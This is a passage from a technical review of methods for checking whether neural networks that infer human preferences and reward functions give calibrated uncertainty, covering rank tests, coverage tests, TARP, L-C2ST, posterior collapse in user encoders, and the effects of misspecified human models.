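An overconfident network produces a U-shaped histogram, because the true θ often lies outside the narrow cluster of draws and gets a very low or very high rank. A posterior that is too wide produces a hump-shaped histogram, because the true θ is nearly always in the middle of the draws. The 59% in the table follows from the normal distribution, where a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the mean. If an overconfident network's standard deviation is half the correct one, its interval extends only 0.82 correct standard deviations to each side, and a normal distribution has 59% of its probability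 within that range.

A sloping rank histogram indicates bias. If the network's estimates are too high, most draws lie above the true θ and low ranks become too common. *Deep inference of simulated strong lenses in ground-based surveys* (2025), which applies the test to a network that analyses images of distant galaxies, interprets a left-leaning histogram as a sign of overestimation.

Small errors are hard to detect. With 1,000 simulated people, the measured coverage of a 90% interval has a standard error of about one percentage point. A standard deviation that is 10% too small lowers the coverage to 86%, which is easy to detect. A test of this size would often miss one that is 5% too small, which lowers the coverage to 88%. Deistler and colleagues advise using between 1,000 and 10,000 simulations. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian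 Computation*, recommend plotting the cumulative share of ranks as well as the histogram. They also summarize the plot with a single number. For each possible rank, they compute how improbable the observed count of lower ranks would be if the ranks were uniform, and they keep the most extreme result.

A failed test does not show where the fault is. The network may need more training, or the code for the simulated person may not match the formula in the training objective. Modrák and colleagues give an example of such a mismatch from ordinary Bayesian software, in which one of their three versions of the same mathematical transformation had an exponent that was off by one. The estimates were only slightly biased, so an informal check would probably have missed the mistake, but the rank test detected it. Similar mistakes are possible in reward encoders because their loss includes a formula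 for choices, ratings or stops.

### Coverage of highest-density regions

Separate histograms for each parameter can miss errors in how the parameters are related. For example, the driver who avoids the motorway may dislike either speed or tolls. A strong dislike of either one could explain the choice without much dislike of the other, so the two weights are correlated in the exact posterior. A network that got the spread of each weight right but treated the weights as independent would give too much probability to the driver disliking both or neither. Modrák and colleagues tested a similar case, in which the incorrect posterior omitted a correlation of 0.8 between two parameters. The ranks of the individual parameters were uniform, but the ranks of their sum, difference and product were not.

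Highest-density coverage tests all the parameters at once. The tester computes the network's posterior density at the true θ, then draws many samples from the posterior and finds the share with a higher density. That share is the credibility level of the smallest highest-density region that contains the true θ. If it is 0.7, the 80% region contains the true θ but the 60% region does not. For an exact posterior, the share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the 90% region contains the true θ in 90% of cases. This is like Thiele's game, except that the player sorts the candidates by density instead of size.

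Hermans and colleagues used this test to study seven inference algorithms, including neural posterior estimation, on seven benchmark problems. The problems came from fields such as particle physics, epidemiology and queueing, and none was about human preferences. The number of training simulations ranged from 1,024 to 131,072. For each amortized method and each number of simulations, the researchers trained five networks and measured coverage on at least 5,000 new simulations, at credibility levels from 5% to 95%. Methods that fit a single data set had to start over for each test case, so the researchers tested them on only 300 cases. Even so, evaluating such a method took about 2,800 days of processor time, compared with about 200 for an amortized one.

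Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was most common with few training simulations, but using many simulations did not guarantee good coverage. Amortized methods tended to be more conservative than the others, possibly because several of the others choose new simulations based on their current estimate. If this estimate wrongly excludes some parameter values, later rounds produce few simulations that could correct the error.

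Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks gave higher coverage on average than a single network, although some of these ensembles were still overconfident. Hermans and colleagues suggest that the average includes some of the uncertainty about the network itself. If the five posteriors have the same width but slightly different centres, their average is wider than any one of them.

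A tester can also correct an overconfident amortized network by reporting a region with a higher nominal level, chosen so that its measured coverage matches the desired level. In the example with half the correct standard deviation, the network's nominal 99.9% interval contains the true value in 90% of cases, so the tester could relabel it as a 90% interval. This correction restores the average coverage over simulated people, but can leave the intervals too narrow for some and too wide for others.

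A posterior can be wrong and still have correct highest-density coverage, because the test depends on the posterior's density at the true θ but not on the direction in which the posterior is off. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023) constructed an example in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*. They shifted the centre of each posterior away from the truth by an amount that depended on the true value, and chose the amounts so that highest-density coverage was correct at every level.

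### Tests with random reference points

Lemos and colleagues proposed Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP) to detect such errors. For each simulated person, the tester picks a reference point r in the space of possible θ and measures the distance from r to the true θ. The tester computes the share of posterior draws that are closer to r than the true θ is. For an exact posterior, this share is again uniform between 0 and 1, as long as the tester chooses r without using the true θ. The credible regions are balls around r, and the test measures how often a ball that holds 90% of the posterior probability contains the true θ.

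Lemos and colleagues proved that a continuous posterior is exact if these balls have the right average coverage at every level and for every rule that picks r from the behaviour x. In practice, the tester approximates this condition by checking a limited number of reference points. TARP detected the bias in the shifted posteriors for every distribution of reference points the researchers tried.

TARP needs draws from the posterior but not its density, so it suits diffusion models and other generators whose density is hard to compute. Lemos and colleagues demonstrated it on reconstructing the 256 pixels of a galaxy's undistorted image from a distorted one, using 500 simulations and 1,000 posterior draws for each. TARP could therefore be useful for a reward function with hundreds of values. But the result depends on how the tester measures distance. If one weight ranges from 0 to 1,000 and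 another from 0 to 1, the first will dominate the distances and the test will hardly detect errors in the second. Lemos and colleagues rescale every parameter to the range from 0 to 1.

### A network that ignores behaviour

A network that returns the prior for everyone passes the basic rank test. Its L draws and the true θ are L + 1 independent draws from the prior, so the rank is uniform. Its highest-density coverage is also correct, because its 90% region is always the same and contains 90% of the prior probability. TARP doesn't detect the problem either if the tester picks the reference points without using x.

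This failure is realistic in preference learning, where a network may stay close to the prior because training stopped too early or because the summary network discards the informative part of the behaviour.

In the example with one number, splitting the simulated people by their behaviour would reveal the failure. Of those with a positive x, 85% have a positive θ, so most of their ranks are in the upper half. Those with a negative x mostly have ranks in the lower half, and the two groups cancel exactly in the combined histogram. Modrák and colleagues proved that whenever a quantity's posterior is wrong but its ranks are uniform overall, some subset of the data has non-uniform ranks. Looking for that subset directly is inefficient, because each group contains fewer people and testing more groups produces more false alarms.

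They solve this by ranking a quantity that depends on x as well as θ. The proof of the rank test still holds, because x is the same for the true θ and for all the draws it is compared with. They recommend the likelihood p(x | θ), which measures how well a candidate θ explains the behaviour. Draws from the exact posterior explain x about as well as the true θ does, whereas draws from the prior usually explain it worse.

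In the example with one number, the likelihood is higher the closer θ is to x. The true θ is closer to x than a random draw from the prior in 80% of cases, and closer than a draw from the exact posterior in 50%. With 99 draws from the prior, the average rank of the true θ would be about 80 instead of 49.5, and a few dozen simulated people would be more than enough to detect the difference.

In experiments by Modrák and colleagues, ranking the likelihood exposed a posterior equal to the prior after a handful of simulations. They also tested posteriors that ignored one data point. With three data points, the test needed about 20 simulations to find the problem reliably. With 20 data points, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations because the incorrect posterior was close to the right one. Ranking the likelihood of the ignored data point alone revealed the problem much faster.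 A tester who suspects that a network overlooks certain inputs, such as a person's first few answers, should therefore rank the likelihood of those inputs separately.

The likelihood is easy to compute for a Boltzmann chooser because it is the product of the choice probabilities. A simulated person that exists only as a program may have no formula for the likelihood, in which case the tester can use TARP with reference points that depend on x. When Lemos and colleagues tried this on a network that returned the prior, placing each reference point at a random distance from the first observation, the coverage was clearly wrong. In the example with one number, choosing r = x makes TARP equivalent to ranking by likelihood, because both sort the candidates by their distance from x.

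Another option is to measure how much the network has learned by reporting the average of log q(θ | x) − log p(θ) alongside coverage, as Hermans and colleagues suggest. The average is zero for a network that returns the prior and, in the example with one number, 0.80 for the exact posterior. It does not replace a calibration test, because an overconfident network can also score well above zero.

### Testing one kind of behaviour at a time

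Calibration is an average over people, so a tester may also want to know whether the posterior is right for one particular x, such as the choices of a person with unusual tastes. The usual way to compare two distributions is a classifier two-sample test (C2ST), in which the tester trains a classifier to tell draws from the network's posterior apart from draws from the exact one. If the classifier can't do better than guessing, the two posteriors are probably very similar. However, draws from the exact posterior are usually unavailable.

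Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023), in *L-C2ST*, get around this by training one classifier on pairs of θ and x. Half of the pairs come from the simulator, so their θ is a draw from the exact posterior for that x. The other half have the same behaviours, but with θ drawn from the network's posterior. For any pair, the ideal classifier would give the following probability that it came from the simulator:

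d(θ, x) = p(θ | x) / (p(θ | x) + q(θ | x))

An ideal classifier's output d equals ½ wherever the network's posterior is right. To check a particular x, the tester draws samples from the network's posterior for that x and averages (d − ½)². Real classifiers are imperfect, so the average is above zero even for an exact posterior. The tester therefore retrains the classifier many times with randomly shuffled labels to measure how large the average gets by chance.

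The values of d also show what is wrong. If the network's standard deviation is half the correct one, d is 0.33 at the centre of the posterior, where the network puts too much probability, and 0.69 at one correct standard deviation from the centre, where it puts too little. The classifier can also detect a network that returns the prior, because it receives θ and x together and can learn that they are unrelated in half of the pairs.

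Linhart and colleagues describe a faster version for invertible networks, like the one Moon and colleagues applied to computer users. It runs the network backwards to turn each true θ into noise, which the classifier then has to distinguish from standard normal noise. The classifiers trained on shuffled labels no longer depend on the network, so the tester can train them once and reuse them.

In one application, Linhart and colleagues tested a network that infers four parameters of a brain model from simulated recordings. The network was trained on 50,000 simulations, and the tests used another 10,000. The rank histograms of the individual parameters showed no problem. Highest-density coverage revealed a problem but not which recordings it affected. The local test showed that the posterior was worst when one parameter, the gain, was near either end of its prior range. If the same happens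 with preferences, a network could look well calibrated across the population but fail for people with the most extreme tastes.

The test's reliability depends on its classifier. A classifier that has learned nothing would return ½ for every pair, so any network would pass. On one benchmark with five parameters and eight observed numbers, the error measured by the local test fell much faster with additional training than the error measured against exact posterior draws, so the test made the network look better than it was. Linhart and colleagues recommend checking the classifier's accuracy and calibration before relying on it.

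### Rewards that behaviour only partly determines

A simulated traveller's choices between two seats give no information about a constant added to the value of both. The rank test still works, because the exact posterior for the constant is the prior. But a test of the raw seat values can miss serious errors in the inferred difference between them, which is what determines the choices.

Suppose the window seat is worth c + h and the aisle seat is worth c − h. The constant c has a standard deviation of 2, which observing choices between the seats cannot reduce. The exact posterior for h has a standard deviation of 0.5, but the network returns 0.25. Its 90% intervals for the difference between the seats, 2h, therefore contain the true value only 59% of the time. But its 90% intervals for the value of either seat contain the true value 89% of the time, because the large uncertainty about c hides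 the error. A test with 1,000 simulated people could not reliably distinguish 89% from 90%.

Kühmichel and colleagues state the calibration condition for any quantity computed from θ, which allows the tester to choose quantities that behaviour can determine and that affect decisions:

- **Reward differences.** For comparisons between options, the tester can rank the difference in value between fixed pairs of options. The unknown constant cancels. If the choice sensitivity β is also unknown, choices determine only β times the difference, so the tester should rank that product.
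- **Differences in action values.** For demonstrations, the tester can compute the total future reward of two actions in the same situation and rank the difference. Moving reward between earlier and later moments, in a way that leaves behaviour unchanged, changes both action values by the same amount and leaves their difference as it was.
- **The best action.** The posterior gives a probability that each action is the best one for this person. Among simulated travellers for whom the network gives the window a probability of about 75%, the window should be the better seat for about 75%.

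A tester can also rank the value that the person would lose if a system acted on the network's posterior, which is the value of the truly best action minus the value of the action the system would choose. This loss is close to what the system's user cares about, but it should not be the only quantity ranked. If a network always returns the prior, the system chooses the same action for everyone, so the loss no longer depends on the observed behaviour and the network passes the test.

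Modrák and colleagues proved that the rank test gives the same result after any strictly increasing transformation of a quantity, such as doubling all reward differences. But dividing each reward function by its own range creates a different test, because the range depends on θ. Modrák and colleagues also warn that each additional quantity raises the risk of a false alarm. With 20 independent quantities and a 5% error rate for each, a perfect network would fail about one test on average.

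A calibrated network can still be very uncertain about some parameters. In *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries*, Hough and Bloom (2026) trained a network to infer 16 properties of pairs of stars and tested it on nearly 5,000 new simulations. The network was well calibrated, but its posteriors were much wider for properties that the data barely constrain, such as age, than for properties that directly affect the measurements.

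### Training for cautious posteriors

Overconfidence often comes from too few training simulations. The loss is an average over the training pairs, and a flexible network can lower it by placing a narrow peak of probability near each training θ. These peaks don't match the θ values of new simulated people. Several methods change the training objective to discourage overconfidence.

Balanced training adds a penalty that favours wider posteriors. Delaunoy (2024) developed it in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, first for classifiers that estimate likelihood ratios and then for neural posterior estimation. In his experiments, the balanced networks were often close to calibrated or underconfident. Coverage-regularised training instead adds the coverage error to the loss.

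Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, take a different approach. They treat the training pairs as an imperfect sample of all the pairs the simulator could produce, and minimise the worst average loss over every distribution within a distance ε of that sample. The distance measures how far one would have to move the training pairs to turn one distribution into the other. Computing this worst case exactly is difficult, so they use an approximation that works for small ε:

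objective = average loss + ε × √(average squared gradient of the loss)

The gradient measures how quickly the loss changes when θ and x move slightly away from a training pair. It is large on the sides of a narrow peak, so the extra term favours smoother and usually wider posteriors. The method reduces to ordinary neural posterior estimation when ε = 0.

The example with one number shows how the robust objective reduces precision. With unlimited training pairs, ordinary training gives the exact standard deviation of 0.45. With ε = 0.1, the robust objective gives 0.56, and its 90% intervals contain the true value in 96% of cases. The network is then more uncertain than the behaviour warrants, so a system that relies on it would ask the person more questions than necessary. With few training pairs, the same widening can offset overconfidence.

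The choice of ε therefore matters, and Laplante and colleagues found that coverage error is a poor guide to it, because in their experiment the error kept falling as the posteriors got wider. They instead choose ε to minimise a measure of miscalibration that penalises posteriors for being too wide as well as too narrow. This measure also avoids the problem with the prior, because it compares the network's posterior with the exact one for each x before averaging.

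They compared the methods on four standard problems with 1,024 to 16,384 training simulations, and trained each network five times. Ordinary neural posterior estimation was overconfident on two of the problems. Balanced training was too cautious on some problems and still overconfident on others when simulations were scarce. Coverage-regularised training was cautious on all but one problem, but was sometimes numerically unstable. Robust training's coverage was close to correct or cautious nearly everywhere, with slight overconfidence on a predator–prey model at the smallest budget. Overall, it also gave the true parameters the highest probability density, whereas the caution of balanced and coverage-regularised training often made their predictions less accurate.

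Robust training took about twice as long as ordinary training on a standard processor and 1.25 times as long on a graphics processor. Searching for a good ε adds much more time. For the predator–prey model, one training run took 93 seconds and the full search took 1,521. That extra time is modest if each simulated person takes a lot of computation to run. When simulations are fast, generating more training pairs addresses the cause of the problem without deliberately widening the posterior.

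### Why a perfect score does not extend to real people

All of these tests draw pairs of θ and x from the same prior and simulated person as the training data, so a network can get a perfect score even if the simulated person is nothing like a real one. To see why, let p_sim(θ, x) be the distribution of objectives and behaviour among simulated people, and p_real(θ, x) the distribution among real people. The tester draws pairs from p_sim and uses them to score the network's posterior q. The distribution of the score therefore depends on p_sim and q, but not on p_real.

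The exact posterior under p_sim passes all of these tests, whatever p_sim is. Suppose a programmer makes a sign error and gives the simulated traveller a choice sensitivity of β = −3, so that the traveller usually takes the seat they like less. A well-trained network will learn that someone who takes the window has a 95% chance of preferring the aisle. This is correct for the simulated travellers, so ranks are uniform, coverage is right at every level, and ranking by likelihood shows nothing unusual. For real travellers with β = 3, the network is wrong 95% of the time.

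Using more simulated people or a more sensitive test would not help, because it would only measure the same agreement more precisely. Thiele notes that calibration tests isolate the errors of a poorly trained network and cannot detect a wrong simulator. Modrák and colleagues say the same of the rank test. Some versions of the rank test draw θ from the posterior for a real person's recorded behaviour, which concentrates the test on objectives plausible for that person, but the network still has to interpret behaviour from the simulated person.

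## Comparing learned reward posteriors with slower, more exact ones

Coverage counts and rank tests pool results from many simulated people, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. A reference posterior, computed by a slower and more exact method, can be compared with the network's posterior separately for each record of behaviour. This comparison measures approximation error but, like those tests, cannot reveal misspecification, because both calculations assume the same prior and human model.

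### Three posteriors for the same demonstrations

Samplers that are exact enough to serve as a reference only work in small environments. Bajgar and colleagues compared two reward encoders, their own QVIRL and the older AVRIL, with ValueWalk on 100 random eight-by-eight grids. ValueWalk, a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler from the same research group, samples sets of action values and converts each set into rewards.

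The reward of each square came from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, which was also the prior. In each grid, a simulated expert gave five demonstrations of five steps each. It chose actions by the Boltzmann formula with β = 2, and the inference assumed the same β. The expert visited at most 25 of the 64 squares, so even an exact posterior stays wide for most squares. ValueWalk drew 5,000 posterior samples per grid.

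| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted choices | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The distance between reward posteriors is the Wasserstein distance, or how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. For scale, shrinking the whole prior to a point at its centre would give a distance of 2.4.

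AVRIL was badly overconfident. Its intervals had a coverage of 52%, and their centres were wrong because they stayed too close to the prior mean. If the centres had been right, that coverage would mean that AVRIL's standard deviations were about 43% of the correct ones.

QVIRL's average coverage is almost perfect, but the prior alone would also cover 90% of the true rewards, with a log density of about −2.52, only slightly worse than QVIRL's. The distance from the reference is more informative. It shows that QVIRL's posterior is off by about a sixth of the prior's standard deviation.

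ValueWalk's own coverage is three standard errors below 90%, so the reference may be slightly wrong too. This may be because the researchers made the highest-reward squares end the episode, a pattern the prior does not include.

AVRIL's reward posterior was 3.5 times as far from the reference as QVIRL's, but its predicted choices were nearly as close. A tester who compared only the predicted choices with the reference would have rated the two methods about equal.

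### Why AVRIL is overconfident

AVRIL returns a variance for each reward but only a single estimate of the action values Q. The variance of a reward R under the exact posterior splits into two parts:

variance of R = average of Var(R | Q) + variance of the average of R given Q

In an environment with known dynamics, the action values Q determine the rewards exactly, so the first part is zero. All the uncertainty about rewards then comes from uncertainty about Q, which a single estimate of Q leaves out. The width that AVRIL reports depends instead on the tuning setting λ.

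Bajgar and colleagues showed this on a nine-square grid with a prior standard deviation of 66, using the same demonstrations for each value of λ. With λ = 0.2, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.2 in five squares where the reference gave between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight of the nine squares, and with λ = 0.1, AVRIL essentially returned the prior.

In the larger experiment, the researchers gave AVRIL two advantages. They let it use the environment's dynamics, which the original version does not use, and they chose the λ that brought it closest to ValueWalk on ten additional grids. Someone working in a larger environment could not choose λ this way, because they would have no reference posterior to compare with.

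QVIRL has a related weakness outside small grids. In continuous environments, its loss can compare the posterior with the prior only at a sample of states, so Bayes' rule no longer fixes the weight of that comparison and the user has to choose it. Bajgar and colleagues applied QVIRL to a lunar landing task, a driving task and two Atari games, and measured returns and how well it predicted new expert actions. The results are good, but they do not establish that the reward intervals have the right width on these tasks.

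### Cautious plans and new questions

The width of a reward posterior can change what a cautious system does. In another small example by Bajgar and colleagues, an agent can reach its goal through a square with an unknown reward or take a detour. Under QVIRL's average reward, the direct route is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2. A planner that subtracts two standard deviations values the direct route at 2.7 and takes the detour. If the network had returned half the standard deviation, the planner would value the direct route at about 5.3 and take it.

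For the 100 larger grids, the researchers computed two plans from each posterior. One maximised the return under the average reward. The other was risk-averse and maximised the average return over the worst 10% of cases, a criterion called conditional value at risk. In the table, 0 is the return of random moves and 100 is the return of the best plan, both under the true reward. Scores can exceed 100 because some other rewards in the posterior allow higher returns than the true one.

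| Posterior and plan | Return under the true reward | Average return over ValueWalk's posterior | Average over its worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average reward | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, risk-averse | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average reward | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, risk-averse | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average reward | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, risk-averse | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

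With QVIRL, risk-averse planning lowered the average score by 17 points and improved the worst cases by less than one point, well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues suspect that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior less accurately than its mean. This may be because QVIRL's posterior is a normal distribution. In the grid of nine squares, many of the reference posteriors had a long tail of low rewards, which a normal distribution cannot reproduce but risk-averse planning depends on.

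AVRIL's ordinary plan did worse than random moves. Bajgar and colleagues write that risk aversion lowered the average return for all methods, but in their results it improved AVRIL's plan on all three measures. AVRIL's risk-averse plan still earned only a little over half as much as QVIRL's under the true reward.

A posterior can also be used to choose which demonstrations to request. In the same kind of grid, each method repeatedly picked the starting square from which a new demonstration would be most informative about the reward. QVIRL learned almost as well as ValueWalk over 30 requests, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten. The researchers conclude that AVRIL's uncertainty changes too little in response to new data to be useful for choosing demonstrations.

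*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem with a variational method, whose uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing questions. The project used Markov chain Monte Carlo instead, restarting the sampler from scratch after every answer. This is manageable in a small grid but would be slow for a system that questions people in real time.

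### User encoders that return the same answer for everyone

The latent vector in VPL, the user encoder of Poddar and colleagues, has no true value to check against, but simulated users still allow a simpler test. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reversed every choice in a user's record and checked whether the encoder's output changed, since two people who disagree on every comparison should not get the same posterior.

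In Kim and Kim's simplest data set, all simulated users like descriptions of birds best and rabbits least, but one type prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. They trained VPL on top of two language models. With the 3-billion-parameter model, reversing the choices flipped the sign of the posterior mean and left the variance unchanged, and VPL predicted 99.7% of choices correctly. With the 8-billion-parameter model, reversing the choices changed neither the mean nor the variance, a failure called posterior collapse, and accuracy was 75%.

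Kim and Kim also used a harder data set with many different prompts, in which each simulated user judges answers by one criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty. With four criteria, VPL collapsed at every setting they tried. No part of the latent vector varied noticeably between users, and accuracy was about 57%, the same as for a single reward model.

With two criteria, the result depended on the weight of the KL term. At one weight, about 90% of the latent dimensions varied between users, but accuracy was only about 0.1 percentage points higher than with a single reward model, so a latent vector that varies between users is not necessarily useful.

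These experiments all used KL weights between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, far below the value of 1 that corresponds to Bayes' rule. There is therefore little reason to expect the encoder's distribution to have the right width, even when the encoder distinguishes users.

Kim and Kim suggest two causes of the collapse. Noisy comparisons of long texts are hard to compress into a short vector, so the vector is unreliable during training. The reward network also receives the full prompt and answer, and can predict most choices without the vector. Once the reward network stops using the vector, the encoder can return the prior for everyone and reduce the KL term to zero. To check this, they replaced the encoder's vector with random noise from the prior, and the predicted probabilities hardly changed.

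As a remedy, they added a loss term that pushes the posterior means for the original and reversed records towards opposite signs and keeps the variances equal. They also made the encoder's distribution more flexible and let the reward network adjust how strongly it relies on the vector. The new method did not collapse at any setting, and accuracy with four criteria rose to about 62%. Training took less than 2% longer.

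After this change, the encoder trains on the reversal test, so the test is no longer independent evidence. Bayes' rule also doesn't require the posterior for a reversed record to mirror the original. In the pet example, a reversed user prefers rabbits to birds, which no simulated user does, so the exact posteriors need not be mirror images. The higher accuracy on new comparisons is better evidence that the encoder now carries information about the user.

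Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, added the same loss term to an encoder that reads survey answers. They also adjusted each person's posterior mean with 100 further training steps on that person's answers. To check for collapse, they gave the system another user's representation and measured how much accuracy fell. For simulated people with known food tastes, it fell by 11.4 percentage points. This is a large drop, because the simulated choices are so noisy that perfect knowledge of a person's tastes would give only 66% accuracy.

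The further training steps change only the mean, so they would not correct a variance that was too small. That matters because the system uses the posterior to choose questions and to decide when to stop asking.

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) report in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* that VPL also collapsed in simulated robot tasks. They describe a numerical failure, in which the encoder's outputs stopped being valid numbers during training. This is a different failure from the encoder returning the prior.

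In a simulated kitchen, one user wants a robot to open the microwave and another wants it to move the kettle. A single reward model correctly predicted 50% of their choices, and VPL predicted 50.4%. VPL's accuracy for each user had a standard deviation of almost 40 percentage points across training runs. We would expect these results from a model that picks one of the two preferences and applies it to both users.

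Kalra and colleagues replaced the encoder with a fixed set of directions along which chosen and rejected behaviours differ most. For a new user, they weight each direction by how well it predicts that user's answers. Accuracy in the two-user kitchen rose to 90%, or 100% when the training data showed who gave each answer. But the weights depend on the average log probability per answer, whereas Bayes' rule uses the sum. They therefore don't reflect growing certainty as consistent answers accumulate, so they can't replace a posterior.

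### Learned decisions against exact ones

Straub and colleagues found that their learned decision maker closely matched an exact formula when they compared the two on 100 sets of parameters, with 60 simulated trials for each. They used the same sampler to infer the parameters with each method, and the network version recovered the true values as accurately as the formula did.

The comparison also helps explain why a posterior is wide. A person who throws short of a target may expect targets to be close or may want to save effort. For a cost function that includes effort and has an exact solution, the learned posterior and the more exact one showed the same strong correlation between the two explanations. The ambiguity therefore comes from the human model and the task, and a better network would not remove it.

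Straub and colleagues simulated 45 trials with a clearly visible target and 45 with a less visible one. This design separated the effects of prior expectations and effort costs better than 90 trials at a single level of visibility, because prior expectations matter more when the target is hard to see, while the cost of effort stays the same.

The 100 test cases used noise parameters between 0.1 and 0.25, a narrower range than the 0.01 to 0.5 used in training, so they provide little evidence about people near the extremes. In the main comparison, the researchers also fixed the noise in the person's senses at its true value, because behaviour depends mostly on the ratio between that noise and the width of the person's prior beliefs.

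### A precise estimate with the wrong width

When a human model has no usable likelihood formula, testers can compare the network's inferences only with the true parameters used in the simulation. Huang and Radev (2025), in *Modeling Multi-Agent Motion Dynamics in Immersive Rooms*, simulated 49 people moving for 60 seconds in a room with a shared virtual display. A network inferred their walking speed, the distance at which they notice neighbours, the randomness of their turns, and how much they approach displayed objects rather than follow other people. The last parameter resembles a preference, although the model contains no reward function.

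Huang and Radev used 300 new simulations to measure calibration error, the average gap between stated and actual coverage. With that many simulations, even a perfectly calibrated network would have an error of about 0.018 by chance.

| Parameter | Error after 3,000 training simulations | Error after 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.207 | 0.070 |
| Distance for noticing neighbours | 0.077 | 0.079 |
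| Objects versus other people | 0.085 | 0.013 |
| Randomness of turns | 0.015 | 0.021 |

Walking speed had the largest calibration error after the smaller training run, even though the network estimated it more accurately than any other parameter. Its posterior variance was 4% of the prior variance after that run and 0.3% after the larger one. When a posterior is this narrow, a tiny error in metres per second can still be large compared with the posterior's width.

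Huang and Radev describe the network as overconfident about speed, but they also report that its coverage was mostly above the stated level, which would mean that its intervals were too wide. The direction of the error is therefore unclear, although its size is clear. Training on ten times as many simulations cut the error for speed to a third but did not reduce the error for the distance at which people notice neighbours.

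## What theory says when the human model is wrong

Even an exact reference posterior can be misleading if the human model behind it is wrong. Statisticians know where such a posterior ends up as data accumulate. Researchers agree less about how much harm a slightly wrong human model does, and some published results seem to contradict each other.

### Where the exact posterior goes

When a person makes many independent choices, the logarithm of the posterior is the log prior plus one term, log p(x | θ), for each choice. With enough choices the prior hardly matters, and the posterior depends on the average of these terms over the person's real behaviour:

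average of log p(x | θ) = constant − KL(p_real(x) ‖ p(x | θ))

Because the constant does not depend on θ, the posterior narrows around the θ whose simulated behaviour is closest to the real behaviour in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, call this value the pseudo-true parameter. It is the person's actual θ if the human model is right, but can differ from it if the model is wrong.

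Suppose a traveller values the aisle seat 0.5 more than the window seat and has a choice sensitivity (β) of 1. The booking site preselects the window, which affects choices as much as adding 1 to the window's value. The traveller then takes the window 62% of the time. A human model that omits the preselection can reproduce this rate exactly by assigning the window a value 0.5 higher than the aisle's. After 100 choices, a typical 90% interval for the window's advantage runs from 0.16 to 0.84, although the true value is −0.5. More choices narrow the interval around the wrong value of 0.5.

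Rare mistakes can also have a large effect. Under the Boltzmann model, a traveller with β = 3 who values the window seat 2 units more than the aisle seat chooses the aisle about once in 400 trips. If the traveller also clicks on the wrong seat 5% of the time, the posterior narrows around a difference of 0.97, less than half the true one. Kelly and colleagues note that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is particularly sensitive to such outliers.

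### A wrong response strength

In the example with one number, x = sθ + noise summarises a person's route choices, and the simulated person has s = 1. If the noise has variance v, the exact posterior for this person has mean x/(1 + v) and variance v/(1 + v), which are 0.8x and 0.2 when v = 0.25.

Now suppose that real people have a different s. The error of the posterior mean is

θ − x/(1 + v) = (1 − s/(1 + v)) × θ − noise/(1 + v)

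Since θ has variance 1 and the noise has variance v, this error has mean zero and variance

E = (1 − s/(1 + v))² + v/(1 + v)²

The 90% interval extends 1.645 × √(v/(1 + v)) to each side of the posterior mean. Its coverage is the probability that a normal variable with mean zero and variance E lies within that distance of zero. For v = 0.25 and s = 2, E is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the error has a standard deviation of 0.72. The interval extends 0.74 to each side, so its coverage is 69%.

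| Real people's s | Coverage with noise variance 0.25 | Coverage with noise variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 25% |
| 1 (simulated person is right) | 90% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 26% |
| 2 | 69% | 13% |

More data make the overconfidence worse. If x were an average over 25 times as many choices, the noise variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.01. With s = 2, the posterior mean would then be close to 2θ, so the error would be about as large as θ itself. But the interval would extend only 0.16 to each side, because the calculation treats the additional data as if they came from the simulated person.

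With s = 1.5 and the larger noise variance, coverage is exactly 90% even though the simulated person is wrong, because two errors cancel. Real people's choices are more informative than the calculation assumes, so the interval is wider than necessary, but its centre exaggerates their preferences. In general, E has its correct value at both s = 1 and s = 1 + 2v. With v = 0.01, the second value is 1.02, so the errors no longer cancel at s = 1.5.

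A rank histogram would not reveal the problem either, even if a tester had measured the true preferences of thousands of real people, because the ranks are also uniform. The tester could find it by splitting the people by behaviour, since the intervals contain the true θ 98% of the time for people with x = 0 but only 67% of the time for those with x = 3. Correct average coverage on real people therefore doesn't prove that the simulated person is right.

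### Why a network can leave even that posterior

These figures assume that the network computes the exact posterior for every x. Training pushes it towards the exact posterior only for behaviour that simulated people produce. For other behaviour, its output is an extrapolation that depends on the network's design and on chance.

In the example with v = 0.25, only 0.3% of simulated people have an x beyond ±3.35, compared with 10% of real people with s = 2. At x = 4, the exact posterior for a simulated person has a mean of 3.2, but the correct mean for a real person is 1.88. A network whose output stops rising at x = 3 would return a mean of 2.4. If its 90% interval had the usual width, it would contain 1.88, while the exact posterior's interval would not. Another network that was equally good on simulated people might curve upwards and return 4. Extrapolation can therefore make the answer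 better or worse, and a test on simulated people gives hardly any indication of which.

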